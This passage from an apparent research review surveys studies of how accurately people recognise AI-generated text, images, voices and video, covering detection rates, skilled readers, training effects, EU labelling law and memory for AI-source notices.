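Suppose one text in five is AI-made and a typical lecturer from this group reads 100 texts. The lecturer will judge about 11 of the 20 AI texts and 29 of the 80 human texts to be AI-made. Only 11 of those 40 verdicts are right, so a text the lecturer judges to be AI-made has about a 28% chance of being so, compared with 20% for a text picked at random. If these were real theses, the lecturer would wrongly accuse about 29 students while catching about 11 who had used AI.

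If the same lecturer judged a text to be AI-made, that verdict would be right 61% of the time if half the texts were AI-made, as in a typical experiment, but only 8% of the time if one in twenty were. The real proportion varies a lot between kinds of text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites estimates that AI wrote over 5% of recent Wikipedia articles and 10% of the abstracts added to PubMed, a database of medical research, in 2024. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect AI authorship, cites research in which more than half of the new books released in 2025 contained AI text. These figures date quickly and depend on imperfect detection software.

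A lecturer with the same d′ of 0.53 who required stronger evidence, so as to accuse only 5% of honest writers, would catch about 13% of the AI texts. If one text in five were AI-made, about 40% of the accusations would be correct. A stricter criterion reduces false accusations but misses more AI texts, and only better sensitivity reduces both errors.

### How ordinary readers do

Ramos searched for studies published in 2025 and 2026 that measured how well people recognise AI-made text, images or voices, and kept 30. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people could not reliably beat chance, and in six they concluded that people could. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two had a margin of error entirely above 50%. People did better on voices and somewhat better on images.

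One of the two exceptions was an experiment in which 576 Hungarian readers identified the author of short narratives 66% of the time. The other was a small experiment on chat conversations, in which women were 85% accurate if the researchers had warned them that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% accurate otherwise.

The count of two in 24 understates how well readers did. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of people judging, regardless of how many texts each person read, so small studies could hardly ever count as clearly above chance. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but did not meet this standard because there were only two of them. Ramos's table also does not list which model wrote the texts, so results on older systems cannot be separated from results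 on newer ones. Still, the average accuracy for application statements and academic writing, weighted by sample size, was 58%, close to what the German lecturers achieved.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate fragments of news on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Six models wrote the AI fragments: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The last three have openly available weights and are small by current standards. Participants gave human and machine fragments almost identical ratings on average, and the differences between the six models were not statistically reliable either. If small open models already produce news that readers cannot tell from human writing, anyone can produce it without using a large provider that marks its output.

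However, the comparison with human writing rests on little data. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so only roughly 46 of the 2,318 judgements were on human text, too few to rule out a modest difference. The reported counts are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements. The comparison among the six models rests on far more data, but all six are old.

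Newer models seem to have made the task harder. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 3,824 people in all. People and models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw a story with one human and one AI answer. Some had to pick the AI answer and others the human one.

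| Task | d′ against GPT-4 | d′ against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

People always did better than chance, but only slightly when they had to find the human answer next to one from GPT-5. These values come from paired texts, so they are not directly comparable with the lecturers' 0.53. The gap between finding the human text and finding the model's is odd, because identifying one text in a pair also identifies the other. The wording of the question evidently changed what people looked for.

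The decline occurred because GPT-4's answers were much longer than the human ones, and people correctly treated length as a sign of AI, while GPT-5's answers were closer in length. The remaining differences were in features such as punctuation and typing errors, which people used only weakly. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors still sorted the GPT-5 answers from the human ones with about 93% accuracy, down from 98% for GPT-4. GPT-5 itself, as a judge, reached a d′ of about 2 on both tasks. Most of the information needed to identify the author was in the text, but the human judges did not use it.

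### The wrong cues

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) is the best-known demonstration of this failure, though the models it tested are now several generations old. It used real self-descriptions from the online profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and users of a dating site, alongside AI-generated ones. A version of GPT-2 trained on the Airbnb profiles wrote the AI host profiles, and versions of GPT-3 wrote the others. Across three main experiments, people identified the source with 50 to 52% accuracy, and a bonus for getting most answers right made no difference.

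The participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing at random. They shared beliefs about AI writing, and Jakesch and colleagues checked whether those beliefs were accurate.

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it to suggest | What it really suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | A human writer |
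| Long words | AI | A human writer |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | A human writer |
| First-person speech | A human writer | Neither |
| Family topics | A human writer | Neither |

The useful cues and the misleading ones roughly cancelled each other out. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group only whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and these answers were a better guide to authorship than direct judgements. A rule that flagged any profile that at least one rater found nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for people asked directly about authorship. The researchers also showed that readers' beliefs about AI writing can be exploited. They trained software to predict which AI profiles readers would take for human, and selected the most convincing. Readers judged 65.7% of those to be human, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people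 had written.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 made mistakes that current models rarely make, so the table is not a reliable guide to spotting AI text today. People also relied on unreliable cues when judging text from a newer model, GPT-4o. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. They tended to attribute the more readable passage to the person. They also expected AI to write in a static, noun-heavy style, so they identified its passage more often when it had that style.

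People in the group without feedback were also wrong most often when they gave the top confidence rating, with fewer than half of those answers correct. This matters outside the laboratory because teachers and editors are most likely to act on a suspicion when they are confident.

Newer models don't write more like humans in every respect. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared essays by 240 people with essays by four ChatGPT models (3.5, 4, o4-mini and 4.5). They measured variety of vocabulary in six ways, such as how soon a writer repeats a word. All four models differed clearly from the human writers, and the two newest differed most. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using a broader set of features and a different kind of text. Neither result implies that AI text has become statistically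 indistinguishable from human text. But readers can't easily count how soon words recur, so such differences may not help them much in identifying AI text.

### Readers who write with language models

The strongest evidence that some people can tell model-written from human-written text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, such as the Associated Press and *National Geographic*. A model wrote a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle, target length and the name of the publication. Readers, who received no training or feedback, judged the articles in five batches of 60, half human and half AI, and explained each decision in a paragraph.

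The researchers first hired five freelancers with varied backgrounds. Those who rarely used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, did badly at spotting AI text. One, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well.

On the first batch, the four other readers had an average hit rate of 56.7% and a false-alarm rate of about 52% (d′ of roughly 0.1), but they were fairly confident, at about 4 on a five-point scale. The five frequent users had a hit rate of 92.7% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3% (d′ of about 3.3). If one text in five were AI-made, an "AI" verdict from a frequent user would be right about 88% of the time, compared with 28% for the German lecturers.

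Only the frequent users went on to the other four batches, which the researchers designed to be harder. For one batch, the researchers had a model paraphrase the articles. For another, they asked the five readers to list the clues they looked for, compiled the answers into a guidebook and told the model to avoid everything in it.

| Who or what wrote the AI articles | Hit rate, majority vote of five | Hit rate, weakest individual reader |
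|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the known clues | 100% | 0% |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, labelling an AI article as human-written. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tested, only the commercial product Pangram came close.

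The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including the habit of listing exactly three items. They also noticed grammar that was too clean, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every expert spoke in the same voice. One reader noticed the names, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet featured somebody called Emily or Sarah. By contrast, the readers with little experience took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected human writers to be more grammatical.

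The five readers' vote was much more reliable than the individual readers because they relied on different clues. The reader who did very badly on o1-pro's articles had come to treat contractions and slang as proof of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. This reader labelled every AI article in the last batch as human. The other four still did well, though they were less confident.

Other research supports the idea that familiarity helps. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 researchers who work on language models judged whether texts in nine languages were written by a person or a model, each working in their native language. They averaged 87.6% accuracy but did poorly on tweets in Arabic dialect.

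Frequent chatbot use alone is a much less reliable predictor of accuracy. Milička and colleagues asked participants how often they worked with AI and found no relation to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found none with GPT-4. With GPT-5, people who used chatbots more were better at picking the AI answer but no better at picking the human one. The kind of use may explain the difference. Russell's frequent users edited and rewrote AI prose, which requires attention to how it is written, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for recipes reads the answer for its content. No experiment has yet tested this by assigning people to different kinds of use.

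### Training, feedback and fatigue

Early attempts to teach this skill achieved little, although it should be teachable if it comes from experience. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues' finding that untrained people judged GPT-3 text at chance, and that instructions and annotated examples raised accuracy only to 55%. Teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% after brief exposure to AI essays and some self-training, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024).

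Verbal instructions seem to help very little. In *DEDICAITE*, 295 university teachers each judged an academic text by a student or by ChatGPT-4.0, and half first received detailed advice on linguistic features. The two groups scored 66% and 63.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, the teachers correctly identified 72% of the human texts and 58% of the AI ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.78, somewhat better than the German lecturers.

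People distinguish the two kinds of text better when they get immediate feedback. Milička and colleagues told half of their participants after every pair which passage was the human one. That group averaged 65.1% over 17 pairs, compared with 55.4% for the group that learned its score only at the end. Its accuracy rose during the session, and its members were no longer wrong most often when they felt most certain. The researchers had not suggested any clues, so people worked out for themselves which of their assumptions were false. The 65.1% average includes the early pairs, so it probably understates their accuracy by the end. It is unknown whether the improvement lasts beyond the session or carries over to another model.

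Jakesch and colleagues also gave some participants feedback after each profile, but it did not help (51.2%). The results may differ because of the material. Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models on thousands of real profiles, which brought the output close to the human originals. Milička and colleagues used one general-purpose model with one instruction and minimal random variation in its output, so its style was probably consistent enough to learn. If so, feedback teaches people the style of a particular system under particular instructions.

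*Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026) reports on an earlier test by Farrell in which only two of 23 postgraduate translation students achieved notable accuracy after training. The paper takes their success as strong evidence of analytical skill because the probability of two students doing so well by luck was about 10%. That is weak evidence by normal standards, and the students would have to repeat their performance to show real ability.

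Attention also declines over a long session. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 news fragments and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Few participants read that many, and the problems with the study's counts apply here too, but the pattern is plausible. Many people scroll past more than 30 items in a sitting without trying to judge the origin of any of them.

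### Do skilled readers refute the claim that people cannot tell?

In Russell and colleagues' study, five people recognised AI text hundreds of times, across three models and two attempts at disguise, which rules out the claim that nobody can. Most people may still be unable to, since the study's less experienced readers were close to chance. It is harder to say how far the five readers' skill would carry over to normal reading conditions.

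The studies differ in text length. An article of several hundred words leaves room for a model's habits to recur, while the profiles in Jakesch's experiments ran from 30 to 90 words. Short texts are not always hard to classify, though. Laubrock reports a separate experiment in which people judged German chat messages by students, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all cut to their first 25 words. For a random pair of one AI and one human message, people's ratings put the two in the right order 82% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3. This is the best evidence on recent models, and people did better than the GPT-5 results would suggest. Laubrock mentions the experiment only as a check on his materials, and the full study is still in preparation, so it is too early to say why these readers did well. One possible reason is that models are bad at imitating casual messages between friends.

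Human editing is a bigger gap in the evidence. In Russell's experiments, a model wrote every AI article from start to finish, and only a model revised it. In ordinary AI-assisted writing, a person often edits the model's text, and may keep two paragraphs and rewrite the rest. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with the help of a Claude Sonnet chatbot. The researcher had warned roughly half of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges then saw one piece from each group and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used AI. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Most pieces were close to verbatim copies of the chatbot's output, so the question often had no correct answer. The 54% is also uncertain, because the 1,999 choices concerned only 41 documents and a few unusual ones could have produced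 it.

Newer models have also come out since GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which all date from 2024. Russell's readers rely partly on knowing the verbal habits of particular systems, and one of the five lost almost all of this skill when a new system came out. Another, who had worked only with OpenAI's models, missed a fifth of the AI articles when tested on Claude and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Words like "delve" also become less useful as clues when people start using them. When the expert readers mistook a human article for AI, about a third of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. Kendro's results suggest that detectable differences will persist for some time, but readers would have to keep relearning which ones to look for.

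Nobody has measured how common the ability to recognise AI text is in the general population. Russell and colleagues found five people who had it, but they chose them for their work with AI text and pooled their votes. Frequent chatbot use does not seem to be enough to produce the ability, since the Czech experiment and Zhao's both surveyed participants' chatbot use and neither found a clear effect. The ability is probably rare, although it may be spreading as more people edit AI drafts at work.

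All of these readers, skilled or not, also knew that they were looking for AI. In the chat experiment in Ramos's review, accuracy was 85% among people who expected a chatbot and 52% among those who did not. The experiment was small, but it suggests that much of people's ability to detect AI depends on having a reason to look for it. Someone casually reading about a food additive has no such reason without a label.

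Skilled readers may be more useful to institutions than to the public. Russell and colleagues recommend them for high-stakes cases, such as an accusation of plagiarism, because they can point to the passages that made them suspicious, while a detector's score does not identify any. The researchers paid each reader $2 per text, so a verdict from five readers costs $10. A university could pay that to check a disputed thesis, but a platform could not pay it for every post.

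## Experiments on pictures, voices and video

The EU requires labels on deepfake images, audio and video only if the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so the law's scope depends partly on how often people mistake synthetic media for real. Researchers have tested this with much the same designs they use for text. Their results range from near-perfect recognition to none, depending largely on which generator made the fakes.

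### Fifty-six papers combined

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They searched for papers in June and October 2024, so nearly all the fakes came from generators that are now several generations old.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
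| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%. *As good as chance*, the preprint of this analysis, describes performance as "consistently at chance level". The more careful conclusion in the published abstract is that detection was not significantly above chance.

The more careful wording is right, because an interval that includes 50% also includes many other values. The interval for audio runs from well below chance to very good accuracy. Experiments differ a lot in how good their fakes are, which widens the intervals. Suppose listeners score 80% in two experiments with crude voice clones and 50% in two with excellent ones. The average is 65%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 37% to 93%. It includes 50%, although listeners in half of the experiments could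 clearly hear a difference. Detection rates in real experiments vary this much too. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which people detected 71% of "easy" deepfake videos and 25% of "very difficult" ones.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower meta-analysis that combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, which was significantly above chance. The broader meta-analysis had an average of 55.5%, which was not significantly above chance, but in practice the two are equally poor. Results differed widely between the 36 studies, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular fake.

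### Fakes against real items

Diel and colleagues also calculated a pooled odds ratio of 0.64, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. People can do worse than chance on fakes, as they did here, if they tend to call everything real.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, also found a clear tendency to answer "real" among 1,276 people who scrolled through a simulated news feed at their normal browsing speed. Participants correctly classified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those containing synthetic material. This hit rate of 0.388 and false-alarm rate of 0.354 give a d′ of about 0.09, which means participants could barely tell the two apart.

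Overall accuracy was 51.2%, ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound. Accuracy was lower for faces (46.6%) than for landscapes (54.7%). For 30 clips shown to some people with sound and to others without, accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because people chose among four answers for clips with sound and two for silent ones. People who said they knew a lot about deepfakes did no better than those who had never heard of them.

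In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) found the same leaning in the United States, Germany and China. They surveyed 3,002 people in the summer of 2022 and analysed responses from 2,609. Each person rated pictures, voice recordings or news texts, half of them machine-made.

| Accuracy | United States | Germany | China |
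|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Images | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

The Germans probably scored better on audio because the German synthetic voices sounded more robotic. Both American and German participants rated machine-made faces as human more often than real ones (78% against 74% in the United States). The machine-made faces came from an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, who generated them with StyleGAN2, an older image generator, and checked them by hand for obvious flaws.

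Both experiments show that fakes could already fool people in a laboratory several years ago, but they cannot show how well people detect fakes made by current systems.

### Recent video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test from 271 real clips of a single person speaking in public and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a description of each real clip and gave it to the generators, so that real and fake clips showed similar scenes. In some versions they also gave the generator the first frame of the real clip.

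An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They could tell the two apart to some degree, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake and would have called the same share of the fakes fake if they had seen no difference. Their d′ was about 0.77, much the same as that of the university teachers in the previous section who judged ChatGPT's academic prose. Shykula and colleagues, whose subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", call the result for fakes "near chance", but this wrongly compares it with 50% instead of 24%.

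The same volunteers also judged clips from two collections of older kinds of deepfake, such as face swaps and re-animated faces. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of those fakes, and were about as accurate on real clips as before. This is good evidence that the newer fakes are harder to recognise, since the viewers, clip length and instructions were the same.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports a similar test with still pictures of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and dented cars. Each of 136 lay people judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures, and overall accuracy was 64.8%. The table compares some of the generators from the two experiments. The d′ values come from the pooled rates, and those for video rest on only 107 to 132 judgements per generator.

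| Generator | Medium | Fakes recognised | Real items called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, given a real first frame | Video | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | Video | 47.5% | 24.0% | 0.6 |
| Kling 3.0 | Video | 58.5% | 24.0% | 0.9 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Video | 76.5% | 24.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Picture | 48.5% | 35.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | Picture | 52.5% | 35.8% | 0.4 |
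| Qwen-Image-Plus | Picture | 93.0% | 35.8% | 1.8 |

For the first row, Shykula and colleagues make the right comparison themselves and conclude that people could not distinguish these clips from real footage. The most convincing fakes in the test therefore came from LTX 2.3, an open model, rather than from the best-known commercial systems. It took about three minutes to make a clip on one high-end processor.

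### Software on the same clips

Automatic detectors also did poorly on the new clips. Shykula and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Nine detectors trained on older face manipulations scored 75.6 to 94.3 on one of the older collections, but 44.0 to 69.7 on the new clips. The students' d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 71, so they did about as well as the best detector.

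Much of the failure came from outdated training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single recent open generator, and it then scored at least 93 on Grok, Veo and Wan 2.6. But it did not improve on Kling, and retraining on LTX clips instead made its average slightly worse. A detector can do very well if its training suits the generator, but a user checking a clip of unknown origin can't know whether it does.

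People and software also make different mistakes. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on face-swapped video. People averaged 74.3% on professional-looking clips and 78.4% on home recordings from mobile phones, while the detectors averaged 61.0% and 53.7%. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, and the detectors by rejecting real videos. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1, never called a real photograph synthetic but caught an average of only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

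### Portraits that most people recognised

Some recent results are better. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 on portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and average accuracy was 85.2%. Two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-made, so if the researchers drew from it evenly, a person who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%, still far below the average. Participants who said they looked at skin and surface texture, or for a painting-like appearance, did somewhat better than others.

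AI-generated portraits in 2025 often had a recognisable polish. Tan and colleagues removed that clue by prompting their generators for the poor lighting and clumsy framing of an ordinary phone photo, and someone who wants to deceive people can do the same.

Accuracy also fell with age. Among people using phones, it dropped by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. The decline was less than half as steep among people using computers.

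### Voices

Audio has the highest average in Diel's analysis, but that average comes from only eight estimates. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that a large share of studies found accuracy on cloned voices between 60% and 80%. In one experiment it describes, researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew, and the participants recognised the clone correctly only 37% of the time. Knowing someone's voice may therefore do little to help people detect a clone of it.

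Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) tested clones made with a commercial system. Listeners identified a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time, and took the clone and the real voice for the same person about 80% of the time. Tang's *VIPBench* (2026) found a weaker match. Its 1,290 listeners compared pairs of recordings of public figures, and when a pair consisted of a real voice and its clone, they heard two different people 41% of the time.

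A listener can correctly identify whose voice they are hearing and still misjudge whether a machine produced it, or the reverse. A fraudulent phone call succeeds if the victim recognises the voice and never considers whether it is synthetic. An imperfect match does not exempt a synthetic voice from the EU's labelling duty, because the Commission interprets "existing" people to include realistic people who could exist.

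Skill with one medium may not carry over to another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge faces and voices. The group did better than chance on both, but the researchers found no evidence that people who were good at judging faces were also good at judging voices. Participants' confidence predicted their accuracy on faces but not on voices.

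### What helps

In Diel and colleagues' analysis, people averaged 65.1% accuracy (interval 55.2–74.5%) when researchers gave them some help. The help included training with feedback, advice from AI detectors, and software that exaggerates a fake's visual flaws. The gains were clearest for video. The ten-point difference from the overall average is only a rough guide to the benefit, because it comes from different sets of experiments with different fakes.

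Training can also make people more suspicious of real pictures. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real ones by five. Their own half-hour course for 32 American intelligence analysts avoided this problem. An expert showed the analysts typical flaws, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and warned them not to rely on any single clue. Accuracy rose by nine points from 72%, mostly because the analysts rejected fewer real photographs. The course took place in 2024 with pictures from the image generators of the time, and the analysts were retested immediately, so the benefit may not last or extend to pictures from newer generators.

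Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Postiglione and colleagues pooled ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, accuracy rose to 89.0% on the professional-looking clips and 92.8% on the home recordings. Pooling works when people notice different flaws, as Russell's five expert readers did with text. It cannot help with clips like those from LTX, in which viewers apparently noticed no flaws.

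### A legal test that depends on appearance

The AI Act defines deepfakes partly by their effect on viewers, so more content falls within the definition as generators improve. Even Grok's clips, the easiest to spot in the video test, passed as real nearly a quarter of the time. The Commission also wants deployers to consider everyone in the audience, including older people, who did much worse than younger people on portraits. Almost any realistic clip of a person speaking could therefore mislead some of its audience.

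Whoever generated a clip can apply this test easily because they know it is synthetic. Anyone else must first establish that AI made it, and a viewer's opinion is weaker evidence when the fake is more convincing. Suppose one clip in five is fake. When a student from the video experiment calls a clip fake, the student is right about 44% of the time if the fakes come from Grok and 21% of the time if they come from LTX with a real first frame, barely better than the 20% expected from picking clips at random.

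The same uncertainty harms people with genuine material. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, participants judged 51.3% of the real receipts and similar documents to be synthetic. An honest customer who sends a shop a photograph of a receipt could easily be accused of forgery, and looking harder at the picture would probably not settle the question. Accuracy was 72.0% for the quickest fifth of answers and 60.6% for the slowest fifth. Tan and colleagues attribute this to people spending longest on the pictures they could not resolve. They argue that courts should treat all visual evidence as open to challenge and combine trained reviewers and AI screening with signed records of a file's origin. But those records depend on the cooperation of whoever made the file, and someone who generates a fake receipt to get a refund has good reason to remove them.

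## Memory experiments with readers

A label can help readers later, when they repeat a claim or decide whether to act on it, only if they remember what it said. The few experiments on this with AI content have tested people within a single sitting. Older research on warnings and distrusted sources covers effects over days and weeks.

### Trivia from six websites

*Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for AI sources. The researchers asked 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50 to imagine looking things up online for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites. After a pilot study, the researchers had chosen three sites that offered AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three that offered human-written content, as Wikipedia does. They did not tell participants about this division.

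Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. Half appeared on AI sites and half on human ones. The researchers paired statements with sites at random for each participant, so a statement's content gave no clue to where it had appeared. After an unrelated task, participants took an unannounced memory test. It mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones, and participants had to say whether each statement was new or name the site where they had seen it.

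Readers remembered the statements well, with an estimated 0.79 probability of recognising an old one, but they remembered almost nothing about the sources. The probability of remembering the particular site was 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When readers had forgotten the site, the probability of remembering whether it was an AI or a human site was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. Of these last two estimates, only the one for human sites differed reliably from zero.

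### How the model separates memory from guessing

Researchers cannot read these probabilities directly from the answers. If a participant reads on ChatGPT's site that volleyball comes from Massachusetts and later names Gemini as the source, they may have remembered that the statement came from an AI site and picked the wrong one, or they may have remembered nothing and guessed. A multinomial processing tree model sets out every route to an answer and gives each step a probability. A computer then finds the probabilities that best reproduce participants' answers.

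In the model that Metzger and colleagues used, a participant recognises the statement with probability *D* and, if they do, remembers the site with probability *c*. If they have forgotten the site, they remember its type (AI or human) with probability *d* and pick one of the three sites of that type at random. If they have forgotten the type as well, they guess "AI" with probability *a* and again pick one of three sites. A participant who does not recognise the statement may guess that it is old, with probability *b*, and then guesses the type and the site.

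The table shows each route a statement from an AI site can take. One column uses the reported estimates (*D* = 0.79, *c* = 0.01, *d* = 0.00, *a* = 0.51, *b* = 0.45), and the other shows what would happen if memory for the type were 0.5 and the other estimates stayed the same.

| Route | Probability | Reported estimates | If *d* were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises statement, remembers site | *D* × *c* | 0.8% | 0.8% |
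| Recognises statement, remembers only that it was an AI site | *D* × (1 − *c*) × *d* | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| Recognises statement, guesses an AI site | *D* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*) × *a* | 39.9% | 19.9% |
| Recognises statement, guesses a human site | *D* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *a*) | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Does not recognise statement, guesses "old" and an AI site | (1 − *D*) × *b* × *a* | 4.8% | 4.8% |
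| Does not recognise statement, guesses "old" and a human site | (1 − *D*) × *b* × (1 − *a*) | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Does not recognise statement, answers "new" | (1 − *D*) × (1 − *b*) | 11.6% | 11.6% |

A participant who picks an AI site at random picks the right one a third of the time. At the reported estimates, participants therefore credit about 30% of the statements from AI sites to a wrong AI site, 43% to a human site and only 16% to the right site, which is barely better than guessing. More of the errors go to human sites because there are three of those and only two wrong AI sites. If participants had remembered half the time whether the site was AI or human, they would have credited about 43% of the statements to a wrong AI site and 24% to a human one.

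Counting errors alone would not measure this memory. Participants who had no memory for the type but guessed "AI" 80% of the time would credit about 47% of the statements from AI sites to a wrong AI site and only 18% to a human site, which would look like good memory. But they would also credit about two thirds of the statements from human sites to AI sites. The model compares both sets of statements, so it can attribute the pattern to guessing.

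### What the test leaves open

The sites carried no explicit AI label, so participants had to know or infer from a description what kind of site each one was, and some may never have sorted the sites into AI and human. Metzger and colleagues did not ask anyone to attend to sources because they wanted to learn whether people make this distinction spontaneously. Their result is weak evidence of how well people remember a notice that states the origin. They plan a follow-up in the United States that makes the source more prominent.

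Memory for the individual sites was also close to zero, so people may have ignored sources in general and not the AI distinction in particular. To find out, researchers would need to compare memory for the AI distinction with memory for another one, such as commercial versus non-commercial sites. The estimates are also uncertain. The standard error for the AI sites is 0.06, so true memory for their type could be as high as about 0.12. Because the researchers pooled everyone's answers, a few participants could have kept careful track of the sources without it showing in the results.

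Participants took the test in the same session as the reading, so they had little time to forget. Most of them probably never connected the statement with its source, which is a failure of binding in the source-monitoring framework. If so, reminding people a week later that they had read something on an AI site would not help them link the statement to that site.

### Memory for explicit AI notices

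Three other experiments did show people an explicit notice. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), German adults read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, food supplements or snacks. For 383 of them, a sentence directly below the text read "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The other 391 saw no note. After rating the text and drafting a message about it, participants said whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

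Only 159 of the 383 (41.5%) said that it had, and 135 (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or AI. People with more years of education were more likely to get it right, as were people who knew more about nutrition. Most of the others had probably not taken in the note, although the text was under 200 words and they had passed two attention checks. The researchers suggest that readers who expected questions about the text may have concentrated on its content.

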